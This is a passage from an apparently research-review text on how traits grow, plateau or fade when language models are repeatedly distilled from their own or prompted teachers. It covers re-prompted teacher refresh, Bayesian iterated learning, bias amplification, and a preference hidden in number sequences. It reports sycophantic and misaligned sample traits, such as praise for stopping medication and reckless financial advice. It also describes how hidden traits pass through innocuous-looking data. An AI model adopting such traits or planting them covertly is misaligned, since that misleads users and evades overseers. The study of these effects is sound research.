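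The paper's explanation of the method is similar to the growth argument. A teacher built from an already concise student and given the instruction again should reason even more briefly than the previous teacher, while a frozen teacher stops making the student more concise once the student has caught up. To test this, the researchers varied M and measured Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, after 99 steps. They used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder competition problems on which the untrained model scored 76.2%.

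| Steps between refreshes | Refreshes by step 99 | Tokens removed, MATH-500 | Tokens removed, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 18% | 11% | 77.5% |
| 50 | 1 | 32% | 17% | 75.0% |
| 30 | 3 | 52% | 29% | 67.9% |
| 10 | 9 | 64% | 46% | 49.6% |
| 1 | Every step | None: answers grew | Almost none | 6.7% |

In the first four rows, more refreshes go with shorter reasoning after the same amount of training. If each teacher shortened the reasoning by the same 18%, two teachers would leave 67% of the original MATH-500 length, four would leave 45% and ten would leave 14%. The measured values were 68%, 48% and 36%. The rough estimate from equal cuts is therefore close for two and four teachers but far too low for ten. Some of the agreement may be luck, since each row is a separate run and the time spent with each teacher differs between rows. With a refresh every ten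 steps, the student may have had too little time to catch up with one teacher before the next replaced it.

The frozen teacher's student may still have been catching up at step 99. If so, refreshing the teacher made the student shorten its answers faster without changing how short they would eventually become. A frozen run several times as long would help show whether refreshing affects the final strength of the trait or only the speed of reaching it. The sweep also gives only indirect support for the claim that each prompted teacher was briefer than the last, because it measured the students without the instruction.

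*CRISP* also follows one chain through a full pass over the training problems, about 425 steps with a refresh every 50. The average length on MATH-500 started at 4,823 tokens. It had fallen by a factor of 1.45 at step 99, about 2 near step 220, and about 2.4 at the end, when it was near 2,000 tokens. The trait kept growing, but much less in the second half of training than in the first. Accuracy on AIME 2024 held at about 70–74% until the length had halved, then dropped to about 57%.

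Every refreshed teacher in this run was prompted to put a correct answer before brevity and not to be too brief on hard problems, yet the chain still became brief enough to lose accuracy on those problems. Re-prompting can thus carry a model past the balance set out in the prompt, at least when one part of the prompt encourages a trait and another part limits it.

The prompt's wording also affects how fast the trait grows. Under the same refresh schedule, an instruction without the warning cut MATH-500 tokens by 57% by step 99, compared with 32% for one with the warning. In the constant-odds model, this would correspond to a larger c. The difference appeared in Qwen3-8B after only one refresh, so a developer might learn a lot about a prompt before committing to a long chain.

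The last row of the table is the hardest result for the growth argument to explain. When the researchers refreshed the teacher after every step, reasoning on MATH-500 became longer and accuracy fell from 95.7% to 60.8%. The limiting form of Prompt Pursuit uses the same schedule, yet Bhargava and colleagues report gains from it. Prompt Pursuit differs in that it trains toward the teacher's distribution with the older form of the KL divergence, and its tasks need much shorter answers than competition mathematics. The divergence does not obviously explain the different results, since *CRISP* found that the older form collapsed within about 100 steps on Qwen3-8B. Shorter answers or less training might explain why Prompt Pursuit did better, but neither paper tests this.

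*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) found similar instability. A student that served as its own teacher diverged because the loop magnified small random changes in token probabilities. A frozen base model was a stable teacher but gave weaker results, and a running average of the student's recent weights worked best. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) instead favours a teacher that stays frozen for a while and then refreshes, since a fast-moving average can also amplify noise. A refreshed teacher magnifies random effects of training along with the intended behaviour, so the prompt may not have caused all of the rise in a score in a re-prompted loop.

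The loop can also strengthen a trait that nobody asked for. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied teachers that see a correct solution to each problem. They counted ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "hmm". A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used 182.5 of them per answer without the solution and 8.8 with it. In training, a teacher whose weights slowly followed the student's shortened answers and hurt performance more than a fixed teacher did. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a feedback loop in which a more confident student becomes a still more confident teacher. Nobody had told the model to sound confident, and a cheerful prompt could have similar side effects, for instance if cheerful answers also tend to leave out bad news.

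Some of these loops hardly test a prompted trait. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) uses each round's model as both student and teacher in the next round, but the teacher's extra context is the correct answer, which changes with every question. A trait prompt specifies the same behaviour everywhere, so its effects have more chance to accumulate.

*OSPD* (2026) is closer in subject because it trains models to keep to a persona in dialogue. It compares five ways of updating the teacher. A slow running average of the student's weights scored highest on both persona measures, at 3.51 and 3.48, while the student's current weights scored lowest, at 3.26 and 3.19. Copying the student into the teacher every 50 steps gave 3.39 and 3.35. The comparison includes no frozen teacher, and the paper scores only the finished models, so the results show which way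 of updating the teacher worked best but not whether the persona grew stronger as the teacher changed.

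## The case that a model's existing biases grow through copying alone

In a re-prompted loop, growth would come from the prompt that returns in every round. Another argument is that biases can grow without a prompt. A student gets only a limited sample of its teacher's answers, and its own tendencies fill in whatever the sample leaves open. If every student starts with the same tendencies, each generation introduces the same small distortion. These distortions can add up and strengthen the tendencies the base model already had.

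Cognitive scientists developed this argument to explain human language. They use the term iterated learning for the process in which people learn a language from others who learned it the same way. *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) reviews simulations and laboratory experiments in which unstructured languages become structured as they pass through many learners who each hear only a small part of the language. The structure comes from what learners find easy, not from deliberate design.

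### Sampling a hypothesis or picking the best one

The mathematical version treats each learner as Bayesian. The learner considers several hypotheses h about how its teacher behaves and gives each a prior probability P(h) before seeing any data. After seeing data d, it updates to the posterior

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′),

where the sum covers all the hypotheses h′. To write data for the next learner, it must act on one hypothesis. It can sample one according to the posterior probabilities or always take the most probable one.

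Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, showed that chains of learners who sample converge to the prior. Suppose the hypotheses of one generation of teachers already follow the prior. Their data then have exactly the frequencies P(d) that a learner expects, and averaging the posterior over those data gives back the prior:

Σ P(h | d) P(d) = P(h), summed over the possible data d.

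The next generation therefore follows the prior too. If any hypothesis can eventually lead to any other, the chain converges to the prior wherever it starts. More examples per round slow this convergence but don't change the final distribution. The chain returns to the learners' original bias without strengthening it.

Learners who choose the most probable hypothesis can exaggerate the prior, as Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths showed in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language* (2007). In a made-up example, a "cheerful" teacher gives cheerful answers 80% of the time and a "plain" teacher gives them 20% of the time. Each learner starts with a 70% prior that the teacher is plain, then sees two answers. Two plain answers point to a plain teacher, and two cheerful ones to a cheerful teacher. One of each favours neither, so the posterior equals the prior. A learner who samples from the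 posterior then chooses "plain" 70% of the time, while a learner who takes the most probable hypothesis always chooses it.

The table starts every chain with a cheerful teacher and gives the share of chains whose learner holds the cheerful hypothesis.

| Generation | Learners sample | Learners take the most probable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 66% | 64% |
| 2 | 48% | 42% |
| 3 | 39% | 29% |
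| 5 | 32% | 17% |
| 10 | 30% | 11% |
| Long run | 30% | 10% |

In the right-hand column, the 70% prior for plainness has become 90%. A 51% prior would also have ended at 90%, because it breaks ties the same way. The share of plain answers changes less, from 62% for a model that followed the prior to 74% for the exaggerated version.

Even these learners do not always exaggerate their prior preference. With three answers per round there are no ties, and a learner with a 70% prior for plain follows the majority. It is equally likely to mistake a plain teacher for a cheerful one and a cheerful teacher for a plain one, so the chains end up evenly split and the original preference disappears. With an 85% prior, the learner decides the teacher is cheerful only if all three answers are cheerful, and about 98% of chains end up plain. Ferdinand and Zuidema, in *An experiment in iterated function learning*,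 give the general rule that chains converge to the prior only if learners are perfectly Bayesian, know how the data arise and sample from their posterior. Otherwise the prior, the data and the way learners choose all affect the result.

People in such chains drift toward what they find natural. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish and colleagues (2007) had participants learn how the length of one bar depended on the length of another, then used each person's answers to teach the next. The chains ran for nine generations and started from a rising line, a falling line, a U-shape or random pairs. All ended on a straight line, usually a rising one, which earlier studies had found the easiest to learn. When Ferdinand and Zuidema repeated the experiment from random pairs, five of their eight chains reached the rising line and the other three had not clearly settled, although some chains had too few participants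 to finish.

### The theorem for language models

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied the argument to language models. Its theorem concerns a chain of Bayesian learners who share a prior P₀ and choose the most probable hypothesis. After enough generations, the learners put all their belief in one hypothesis at a peak of P₀, even if the initial preference for it was slight.

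Their chain can also include an interaction phase, in which the learner tries out its hypothesis and discards it if it fails. The chain then ends at a peak of the prior among the surviving hypotheses. They illustrated this by rerunning a simulation from language research with four objects, which combined two colours and two shapes, and four possible names. The learners' prior favours languages with short descriptions, so the most probable language uses one name for everything. Under copying alone, this language took over even though it can't distinguish the objects. When learners also had to use the names to tell a partner which object they meant, the chain instead settled on a systematic language, in which each name had one symbol for colour and one for shape.

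The proof replaces a random set of m examples with its average. On average, student t takes the hypothesis h that maximises

E[log p(d | h)] + (1/m) log P₀(h),

where the expectation covers data from the previous teacher. The first term is largest at the teacher's own hypothesis and so favours faithful copying. The second pulls toward the prior, but more weakly as m grows. Ren and colleagues conclude that too many examples slow the chain down.

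The formula also implies that a chain can stop altogether. A student moves from the teacher's hypothesis a to another hypothesis b only if

(1/m) log [P₀(b) / P₀(a)] > D(p(· | a) ‖ p(· | b)),

where D is the KL divergence. If a and b produce clearly different answers, a large enough m keeps the student at a, whatever the prior prefers. In the example with cheerful and plain teachers, two answers per round are already enough. All the movement in the right-hand column comes from unrepresentative samples, which the averaged formula leaves out. "Guaranteed" growth therefore depends on small samples or on hypotheses that shade into one another.

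The theorem assumes that every student starts with the same prior and learns by Bayesian updating. The first assumption holds if each student starts fresh from the same model, but not if weights carry over between rounds. Ren and colleagues report similar trends even without a shared prior, in chains that alternate between different models. They concede that ordinary training is not strictly Bayesian, partly because developers stop it early, but argue that it still makes the student more likely to produce its predecessor's examples.

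### Tests with examples in the context

Most of Ren and colleagues' experiments don't change the model's weights. Each generation is a fresh copy of the same model, with the previous generation's examples in its context. In one task, the examples showed which combinations of objects switched on a light. The model inferred a rule that labelled each of five objects "on", "off" or "undetermined", depending on whether it could switch on the light. It then wrote new examples that followed the rule. Over the generations, the model's probabilities concentrated on a few of the 243 possible rules.

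To create a bias, the researchers renamed one object "screen" and added the irrelevant sentence "Turn off the screen after the experiment" to the instructions. They kept a sentence of this kind in every generation's prompt, so the chain is a re-prompted loop without distillation. They tried six prompts of different strengths. When the examples gave only weak evidence against the bias, five of the six led the chain to near-certainty that the screen was "off", although the correct answer was "undetermined". This result was harder to produce when the evidence was stronger.

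In another version, which tested the interaction phase, the biased answer was now correct and the chain started from eight examples. The last generation's rule should still have explained all eight.

| Model and procedure | Original examples explained, out of 8 | Chains ending with the screen "off" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106), copying only | 4.8 | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106), external check | 7.7 | 80% |
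| Claude 3 Haiku, copying only | 6.4 | 90% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, external check | 7.5 | 90% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, copying only | 5.5 | 20% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, external check | 6.5 | 30% |

Copying alone lost information about the original examples, but an external program that checked each rule against those examples recovered much of it. The Mixtral chains are a counterexample to the claim that biases always grow. Guessing among the three possible answers would give "off" a third of the time, and the chains ended on "off" less often than that. But each figure comes from only ten target rules.

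In the second task, which resembles a seeded loop, a model extended a list of acronyms, each standing for a series of words. Ren and colleagues expected models to prefer acronyms that are common words, because models tend to produce frequent words. They called these acronyms easy and the others hard. Each chain started with 20 examples, either half or most of them hard, and each generation then wrote 20 more from its predecessor's examples.

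| Easy acronyms at the start | After copying alone | With only hard examples passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 22% |
| 20% | 94% | 25% |
| 30% | 93% | 45% |
| 40% | 98% | 34% |
| 50% | 96% | 50% |

The share of easy acronyms rose in every chain under copying alone, and the hard style introduced by the examples faded. This is the paper's clearest case of a model's own preference overcoming a seeded tendency. Still, 20 examples in a context are much weaker evidence than the thousands of answers a distillation run might use, and the theorem's formula gives the prior more weight when m is small.

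Ren and colleagues also ran a training experiment, applying DPO repeatedly to Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In each round the model wrote several answers to each question, another language model ranked them by helpfulness, and DPO trained the model to favor the best answer over the worst. The answers grew much longer than those of models trained by SFT or by a single pass of reinforcement learning from human feedback. When the researchers told the judging model that it was "a laconic agent" and preferred concise answers, length grew more slowly and helpfulness stayed high. A stronger demand for brevity made the answers less helpful.

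This fits the theorem's account of the interaction phase, but it is poor evidence that copying alone strengthens a bias. Language-model judges often favour long answers, so the judge may have selected for length in every round. The effect of the instruction to the judge also suggests such selection.

### Political bias in GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested training on a model's own text more directly in *Bias Amplification*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 1,518 American political articles to produce generation 0. One third of the articles came from left-leaning outlets, one third from centrist outlets and one third from right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token block of the articles, and the researchers fine-tuned it further on those continuations to produce the next generation. They repeated this up to generation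 10, carrying the weights over each time, and never gave the model a political instruction.

A classifier trained on articles from rated outlets labelled each continuation as left, centre or right. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-2's continuations were 47.9% centrist, 46.8% right-leaning and about 5% left-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 54.5%. After generation 2, that share was significantly higher again with all three methods of generating text.

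The drift therefore began before the model had copied itself, so copying cannot explain all of it. The centre label was slightly ahead at the start but did not win, as the most common label would if labels were hypotheses and the theorem applied. The three ways of generating text also exaggerated the model's habits in the training data, because each leaves out some of what the model might have written. Deterministic generation takes the most likely token each time, beam search looks for a likely sequence, and nucleus sampling (with the setting used here) drops the least likely tokens, which together make up about 10% of the probability. In this respect the GPT-2 loop is more like learners who take the most probable hypothesis than learners who sample.

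Falling text quality makes the later scores hard to interpret. By generation 4, one continuation of an article about Donald Trump kept repeating "He is a man of action", and the classifier gave it a 99.5% probability of being right-leaning. By generation 10, when most continuations had become incoherent, the text was largely the words "the president" repeated, and the probability was 58%.

The researchers tested ways to stop the drift under deterministic generation. Training for five times as long to encourage overfitting helped only in early generations and damaged quality further. Replacing 10% of each round's data with real articles, or keeping all earlier data in the training set, prevented both the drift and the loss of quality, and reduced the bias. In the published abstract, however, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that bias amplification persists even when the loss of quality is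 mitigated. The effect of human text on the bias is therefore less certain than the first version suggested. None of the six training set-ups in that version repeated the training on human articles alone. Such a control would have shown how much drift ten more rounds of fine-tuning cause without any copying.

Wang and colleagues explain the growth through the direction of training. They split the weights into an unbiased part and a biased part, θ_biased, and project the gradient of the loss L onto the latter:

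c = (θ_biased / ‖θ_biased‖) · ∇L.

Training moves against the gradient, so if c is negative, each step increases the bias. This can happen even with balanced data if a useful feature of the text shares weights with the bias. Sampling error also contributes, according to an appendix, because a finite sample tends to lose the model's rarer outputs. The account describes growth better than it predicts it, since a developer can't tell from the formula in advance whether c will be negative for a given trait.

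Their simulation fits a distribution to samples from the previous round, but exaggerates that round's distribution by weighting each sample by the probability it had there. With large samples, this amounts to squaring the distribution each round and rescaling. Starting from a balanced distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a biased one with a mean of 0.6, the calculated fitted means are 0.57, 0.58 and 0.59, approaching 0.6 as the curve narrows. Without the weights, the fitted distribution stayed where it was for ten generations, so faithful copying from large samples did not strengthen the bias in the researchers' own comparison.

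### From an existing bias to a prompted trait

A prompted trait is usually one that the base model does not favour, or the developer would not need the prompt. In a seeded loop with fresh starts, each student starts with the base model's prior and learns from answers written without the prompt, so the theory predicts that the trait will fade. Learners that sample a hypothesis would return the trait to the base model's level, and learners that take the most probable hypothesis might push it lower. Only a trait that the base model already favours should grow this way. If a model leans toward flattery, flattery might grow even in a chain that started with a prompt for bluntness.

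How quickly a trait fades depends on how much data each student gets. Suppose the base model's prior carries as much weight as 20 answers, of which 2 are cheerful. For a teacher who is cheerful in a fraction p of answers, and ignoring sampling noise, the most probable rate for a student who sees m answers is

p′ = (mp + 2) / (m + 20).

If the share of cheerful answers started at 60%, it would fall to about 13% after ten rounds of 60 answers each, but only to about 51% after ten rounds of 1,000. With enough answers per round, decay toward the prior could look like a plateau in any experiment of practical length.

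Later seeded loops fit this prediction better than they fit guaranteed growth. Roe and colleagues worked with models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that most traits changed little from round to round. Vo and colleagues found that the owl preference faded slowly in their chains, which is the predicted direction because the base model has no particular preference for owls. The slow pace is harder to explain, because lists of numbers seem to carry very little evidence about owls, and the prior should dominate quickly when evidence is weak.

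The prediction changes if each generation's model is given the prompt again when it writes examples. Ren and colleagues define a model's prior as its belief given the instructions in its context, so a repeated instruction can turn an unlikely answer into the favoured one, as the sentence about the screen did. But each model in their chains had the instruction both while learning from examples and while writing new ones, whereas the student in prompt distillation trains without it. The base model's prior would then weaken the trait during training and the prompt would strengthen it during writing, so the trait could settle where the two effects cancel out.

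## The case that plain imitation preserves a trait at most

Roe and colleagues argue that a student trained to imitate its teacher does best when it behaves exactly as the teacher does, so nothing in the training pushes it to show more of the trait. In practice, each copy is slightly worse than the model it copies. If every generation starts fresh, only the training data carry the trait forward, so a later student cannot recover what an earlier one failed to learn. The trait can then hold steady or fade, and any growth needs another explanation.

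The title of their paper calls repeated fine-tuning "mostly idempotent". An operation is idempotent if doing it a second time changes nothing. Rounding to the nearest ten is an example, because 47 becomes 50 and rounding 50 leaves it at 50. If F stands for one round of the loop, idempotence means

F(F(M)) = F(M).

The first copy may differ from the model M, but later copies mostly keep the trait at the first copy's level. In many of the chains, however, the trait faded.

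Even a small loss per round matters over a long chain. Let b be the base model's trait score, s₀ the seed model's score, and r the share of the difference that each student keeps. After k rounds the score is

b + rᵏ(s₀ − b).

If each round keeps 95% of the difference, 74% of it remains after six rounds and 36% after twenty. If each round keeps 99%, 94% remains after six rounds and 82% after twenty. A six-round experiment may therefore be too short to distinguish a steady trait from one that is slowly disappearing.

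### Seven traits in two kinds of text

The seven traits were mystical bliss, misalignment, hopelessness, superstitious optimism (which the paper calls "lucky"), sycophancy, caution about NVIDIA stock, and misanthropy. In one "lucky" seed example, someone short of time is told that a "golden thread" will guide them. The misalignment examples contain reckless financial advice, such as putting a whole bonus into one start-up.

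In the main chat experiments, every student started fresh, and the seed set often held fewer than 30 examples. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Meta's much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers varied the number of seed examples and the number of answers sampled in each round.

The document experiments simulate a different route, in which text written by one model ends up on the web and later models learn from it. The model gets an opening such as "Teenager wins national science competition" and continues it. Roe and colleagues tested only bliss, misalignment and caution about NVIDIA this way, because the other traits are hard to define outside a conversation. They used Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B.

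### What happened in the chat runs

The "lucky" trait grew in Qwen3-4B when the seed model trained on 24 examples and each later student trained on 30 or 40 sampled answers. With 26 seed examples, the trait's score fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Two more examples of superstitious optimism should not weaken the trait, so its growth probably depended on chance details of those runs.

The best evidence for a plateau comes from the bliss trait. It grew in only one setting of the small-sample runs shown in the main results. When each student trained on 250 or 1,000 answers, the score stayed roughly level, and with enough seed examples the trait lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing. To keep 90% of a trait over 20 rounds, each student must keep about 99.5% of it. If the scores are accurate, copying from a few hundred answers loses very little, and the claim that imitation is lossy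 fits the small-sample chains better than the larger-sample ones.

The results for hopelessness were less consistent. The untrained models scored only about 2 and 4.5 for it, yet chains with certain numbers of seed examples climbed to between 83 and 99 or above, while chains with slightly more or fewer fell back. Many of the high-scoring chains had collapsed into repetition. The climb is also hard to reconcile with the Bayesian argument, under which a trait the base model hardly ever shows should fade.

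Sycophancy started higher, at about 20 in both models, and also rose for a few seed sizes. The answers stayed fluent while praising plans to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils. Chains for misalignment and for caution about NVIDIA stayed flat or decayed. The chat results cover six of the seven traits because misanthropy appears only in the preference-training runs.

### Twelve rises in 270 document runs

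Twelve of the 270 document chains (about 4%) met the 15-point rule for amplification. Five of these were for bliss, five for caution about NVIDIA and two for misalignment. In Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew in some chains with 30 documents per round, but held steady or decayed with 50.

Noise in the scoring could explain much of this, but probably not all 12. Roe and colleagues took a setting that had produced growth, with 114 seed documents and 30 sampled ones, and changed the batch size and learning rate, which control how training updates the weights. Most of the changes led to decay, but several chains grew again. Scoring noise alone would be unlikely to produce growth that often.

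### Running the same chains again

Whether a trait grew in reruns of the chat chains depended on the trait and on whether the researchers kept the original seed model. With that model, sycophancy grew in five of ten reruns, but the trait in the "lucky" case shown in the main results grew in none of ten. Neither trait grew in any rerun when the researchers retrained the seed model.

The table gives all their reruns with the standard set-up, which cover several settings for most traits.

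| Trait | Growth with the original seed model | Growth with a retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Caution about NVIDIA | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The right-hand column is weaker evidence against growth than it looks, because many of the retrained seed models never acquired the trait. The seed sets were only just large enough to instil it. For sycophancy, the smallest sets that brought the score past 5, 20, 40, 60 and 80 had 2, 14, 16, 16 and 18 examples respectively. These reruns suggest that growth is unlikely to happen by accident. The left-hand column is a better test of whether students can exceed their teachers, and its results vary greatly by trait.

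### Why small samples make a chain wander

Suppose a teacher is gloomy in half its answers and the student trains on 30 of them. By chance, 18 might be gloomy, and a student that copied this sample perfectly would be gloomy 60% of the time. The third generation trains only on the student's answers, so its sample will vary around 60% rather than the original 50%. Over generations, the share rises in some chains and falls in others.

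Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, works this out exactly for a simple model that learns only how often each word occurs. If a word has frequency p and the next generation learns from M sampled words, the expected frequency is still p, with a variance of

p(1 − p) / M.

The process is the same as Wright–Fisher drift in population genetics, in which gene variants spread or die out by chance in a small population. The probability that a word with frequency p is missing from a sample of size M is (1 − p)ᴹ, and in this model a missing word never returns. If a trait appears in 5% of answers, about one in five samples of 30 answers would not contain it. A student that starts from the base model and trains on such a sample would probably return to the base model's rate.

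The variance after k rounds is p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − 1/M)ᵏ]. The table applies this formula to a trait that starts at 50%, assuming each answer either shows the trait or doesn't.

| Answers per round | Standard deviation after six rounds | Chance of being at least 15 points up |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 points | 24% |
| 40 | 19 points | 23% |
| 250 | 8 points | 3% |
| 1,000 | 4 points | Under 0.01% |

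This matches the general pattern in the experiments, where the trait grew mostly in small samples and stayed level in larger ones. But pure drift is as likely to raise a score from 50% as to lower it, and many more of the real chains fell than rose, so they probably combined drift with a steady loss.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) describes the same process as a random walk whose step size depends on the sample size. In its simplest example, each generation draws n numbers from a bell curve centred on the previous generation's estimate and averages them to get its own. Every round adds 1/n to the variance of the estimate, which keeps growing unless the samples grow too. A biased estimation method also pushes the walk in one direction, as a loss in copying would.

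In another of their examples, each generation estimates the width of the curve instead of its centre. Almost every chain ends with a width near zero, but the average squared error grows without limit because a few chains become very wide. Sampling alone can therefore produce a few large rises among many fading chains.

These calculations assume that each round uses new random draws. *Break Step* (2026) examines samplers that replay the same draws in every generation, so the errors add up in the same direction instead of partly cancelling. Three of the small models tested became incoherent within three generations. The random-walk model therefore doesn't apply when a developer resets the sampler to the same random seed each round.

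### What chance does not explain

Drift can explain isolated rises like those of the "lucky" trait, but it explains the results for hopelessness less well. Hopelessness grew in 20 of 30 reruns from the original seed models, while drift starting from 50% with 40 answers per round would take a trait past the 15-point threshold in perhaps three chains out of ten.

The narrow margin in the seed sets suggests that a student might also become more hopeless than its teacher by generalising too broadly from a small sample. In one of these settings, for Llama-3.3-70B with 40 answers per round, hopelessness grew in eight of ten reruns. As few as 18 seed examples had brought the hopelessness score past 80. A teacher that is hopeless in half its answers supplies about 20 hopeless examples in a round of 40, which on their own might be enough to bring the student past 80. The 20 ordinary answers would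 pull the other way, and the experiment did not measure which effect is stronger. With hundreds of answers, the student would have a better chance of learning the right proportion, which would fit the level scores in the larger bliss runs.

If this explanation is right, the claim that a student won't exceed its teacher is too strong for small data sets. The training objective doesn't reward exceeding the teacher, but a student that has seen only 40 answers can still overshoot.

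### Objections to the plateau

Sample size also changed the amount of training. Roe and colleagues updated the weights after every two examples, so one pass over 30 answers gives a student 15 updates, while one pass over 1,000 gives it 500. Some of the decay in small samples may come from stopping training before the student matched its teacher, rather than from information missing from the answers. Training for longer on the same 30 answers would help separate these two causes.

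The seed examples were also extreme. The team chose them after seeing no growth in more realistic set-ups, reasoning that a trait that does not grow under aggressive conditions is unlikely to grow under milder ones. This makes sense for sampling and training noise, but it's less convincing for the trait itself. An extreme trait may already be near the top of the scale, and its odd style may be far from anything the base model would write. A mild tendency to flatter has more room to grow and might fit better with what the model already does.

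With only 12 questions per trait and a single judge model, a drift of a few points would be hard to see, especially in a chain that looks level. Vo and colleagues compare the decay in these chains with their own only qualitatively, because the scores come from a judge reading text that openly shows the trait. Roe and colleagues chose open-ended questions to generate the training data partly because these seemed to make growth more likely, and they expect other questions to give somewhat different results.

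All the models came from two families, the conversations lasted one turn, and the data sets were tiny compared with a commercial developer's. The researchers report that increasing the number of examples ten- or a hundredfold seemed to make less and less difference, but caution that this may not hold for pretraining. They did not test any of the most capable models of the time.

Other experiments report growth under imitation. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on biographies of people in 28 professions, then repeatedly on biographies it wrote itself. They measured how much better the model recognised a person's profession for one gender than for the other. They report that bias grew in all their set-ups, including those that restarted the model in each round. In one set-up that kept the model's weights between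 rounds, the gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. In another, it reached 18.8 in the second round, then fell back to 13.5. In the first of these set-ups, the model made slightly fewer stereotyped choices on a separate test at the end than at the start, so the size and even the direction of the change depend on the measure.

Each round used thousands of biographies, so sampling drift can't explain much of that rise, but the sampling temperature might. Proskurina and colleagues used a temperature of 0.9, which makes likely words slightly more likely than they are under the model's own probabilities. If each generation copied the resulting text exactly, a word initially chosen 60% of the time over a single alternative would be chosen about 67% of the time after five rounds.

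In a revised version of their GPT-2 experiment, Wang and colleagues exaggerated the model's preferences much more by having it always take the most likely continuation. The share of right-leaning articles rose from 53.7% in generation 0 to 67.6% in generation 6 and then levelled off. In both experiments, the bias also existed before the model trained on its own text. The two experiments show that repeated training on model-written text can strengthen an existing bias, but neither contradicts the narrower claim that faithful copying from a large sample leaves a planted trait roughly unchanged.

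### The missing prompt

Roe and colleagues did not test the re-prompted loop. They never gave a later teacher a trait prompt, and even the seed model learned its trait from example answers.

The argument about imitation still applies in that loop, but each student's limit is its teacher's score with the prompt, which can be well above the previous student's score without it.

The bliss chains that stayed level suggest that copying can lose very little of the trait with a few hundred answers per round. If the same holds for prompted answers, even a prompt that adds only a little to an already trained model would keep the trait growing.

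## The case that a hidden trait fades slowly

In Roe and colleagues' loops, the students trained on answers that openly showed the trait. Vo and colleagues trained their students only on numbers, and a preference for owls still lasted ten generations, though it weakened. Their experiment is a seeded loop with fresh starts, so no later teacher gets a prompt about owls.

### From owl text to numbers

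The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. To make the first teacher, the researchers paired each of 15 questions with six answers from a pool of ten, all of which name the owl. About a third of the questions ask for an animal. The rest are prompts like "Describe something beautiful", so the model also learned to bring up owls when nobody had asked about animals. After six passes over these 90 pairs, the model mentioned owls in every answer to the test questions.

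The teacher then continued 30,000 number sequences. Each prompt gave it three to six random integers below 1,000 and asked for eight more. A filter kept only outputs made of digits, spaces and simple punctuation, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on these for two epochs. This student then generated the next 30,000 sequences, and the procedure was repeated until generation ten.

The researchers ran three such chains, each from its own teacher, and two controls. In one control, the teacher answered the number task mostly with text, so only 444 of its 30,000 outputs passed the filter and the preference never took hold in its students. The other control started from the unmodified base model and ran for two generations.

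### What was left after ten generations

The table pools the three chains. The activation readings come from the twenty-fourth layer and measure movement from the base model in the teachers' direction.

| Generation | Answers mentioning owls | Activation reading, relative to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (teacher) | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 55.6% | 0.71–0.80 |
| 10 | 21.1% | 0.56–0.58 |

The base model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers, so the last students were still well above its level. The rates in the three chains were similar, at 18%, 20% and 25%. In generation one, 15 to 18 of the 20 test questions drew at least one mention of owls, but by generation ten only six to nine did.

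The two measures have different scales, so their different results for how much of the trait survived don't necessarily conflict. A student can move more than half as far as its teacher and still mention owls less than half as often.

### Why the first step costs the most

The first student's owl rate was 42–47% lower than its teacher's, while later students lost about 8–12% per round on average. The activation reading fell by 20–29% in the first round and by about 3% in each later one.

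The kind of training data changes only in the first round. The teacher learned about owls from text, and its student had to learn the preference from numbers. Any part of the preference that doesn't affect the numbers is lost in that round. The part that remains has already passed through numbers once, so it is probably more likely to do so again.

Some of the drop also comes from the measurements. The researchers built the activation direction from teachers, so a teacher scores near the top of the scale by construction. The teachers also went far beyond an ordinary fondness for owls, mentioning them in 89 of 90 answers to ten questions that gave no reason to name a favourite animal. Because the keyword rate can't exceed 100%, it can't show how much of this excess the first student lost.

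*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* offers one explanation for why numbers can carry a preference for an animal and why that preference takes so long to fade. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) prompted a teacher to love cats, had it write number sequences, and tested how well the same model predicted them. With the cat prompt in its context, the model's average loss was 0.141 lower per token than without it, which makes a typical 20-token sequence about 17 times as likely. Adding a single cat direction to the activations, with no prompt, lowered the loss by about a third as much.

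Thousands of these sequences can therefore give a model with the same weights strong evidence about the teacher, even though they look like arbitrary numbers to a person. Part of the difference may come from the prompt's effect on formatting rather than from anything to do with cats. But strong evidence in every round would help explain why the base model's own tendencies return so slowly.

### Slow decay or a floor

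After the first round, the activation reading fell more and more slowly. Vo and colleagues describe its path with a power law, in which the reading πₖ at generation k is proportional to

k^(−0.11).

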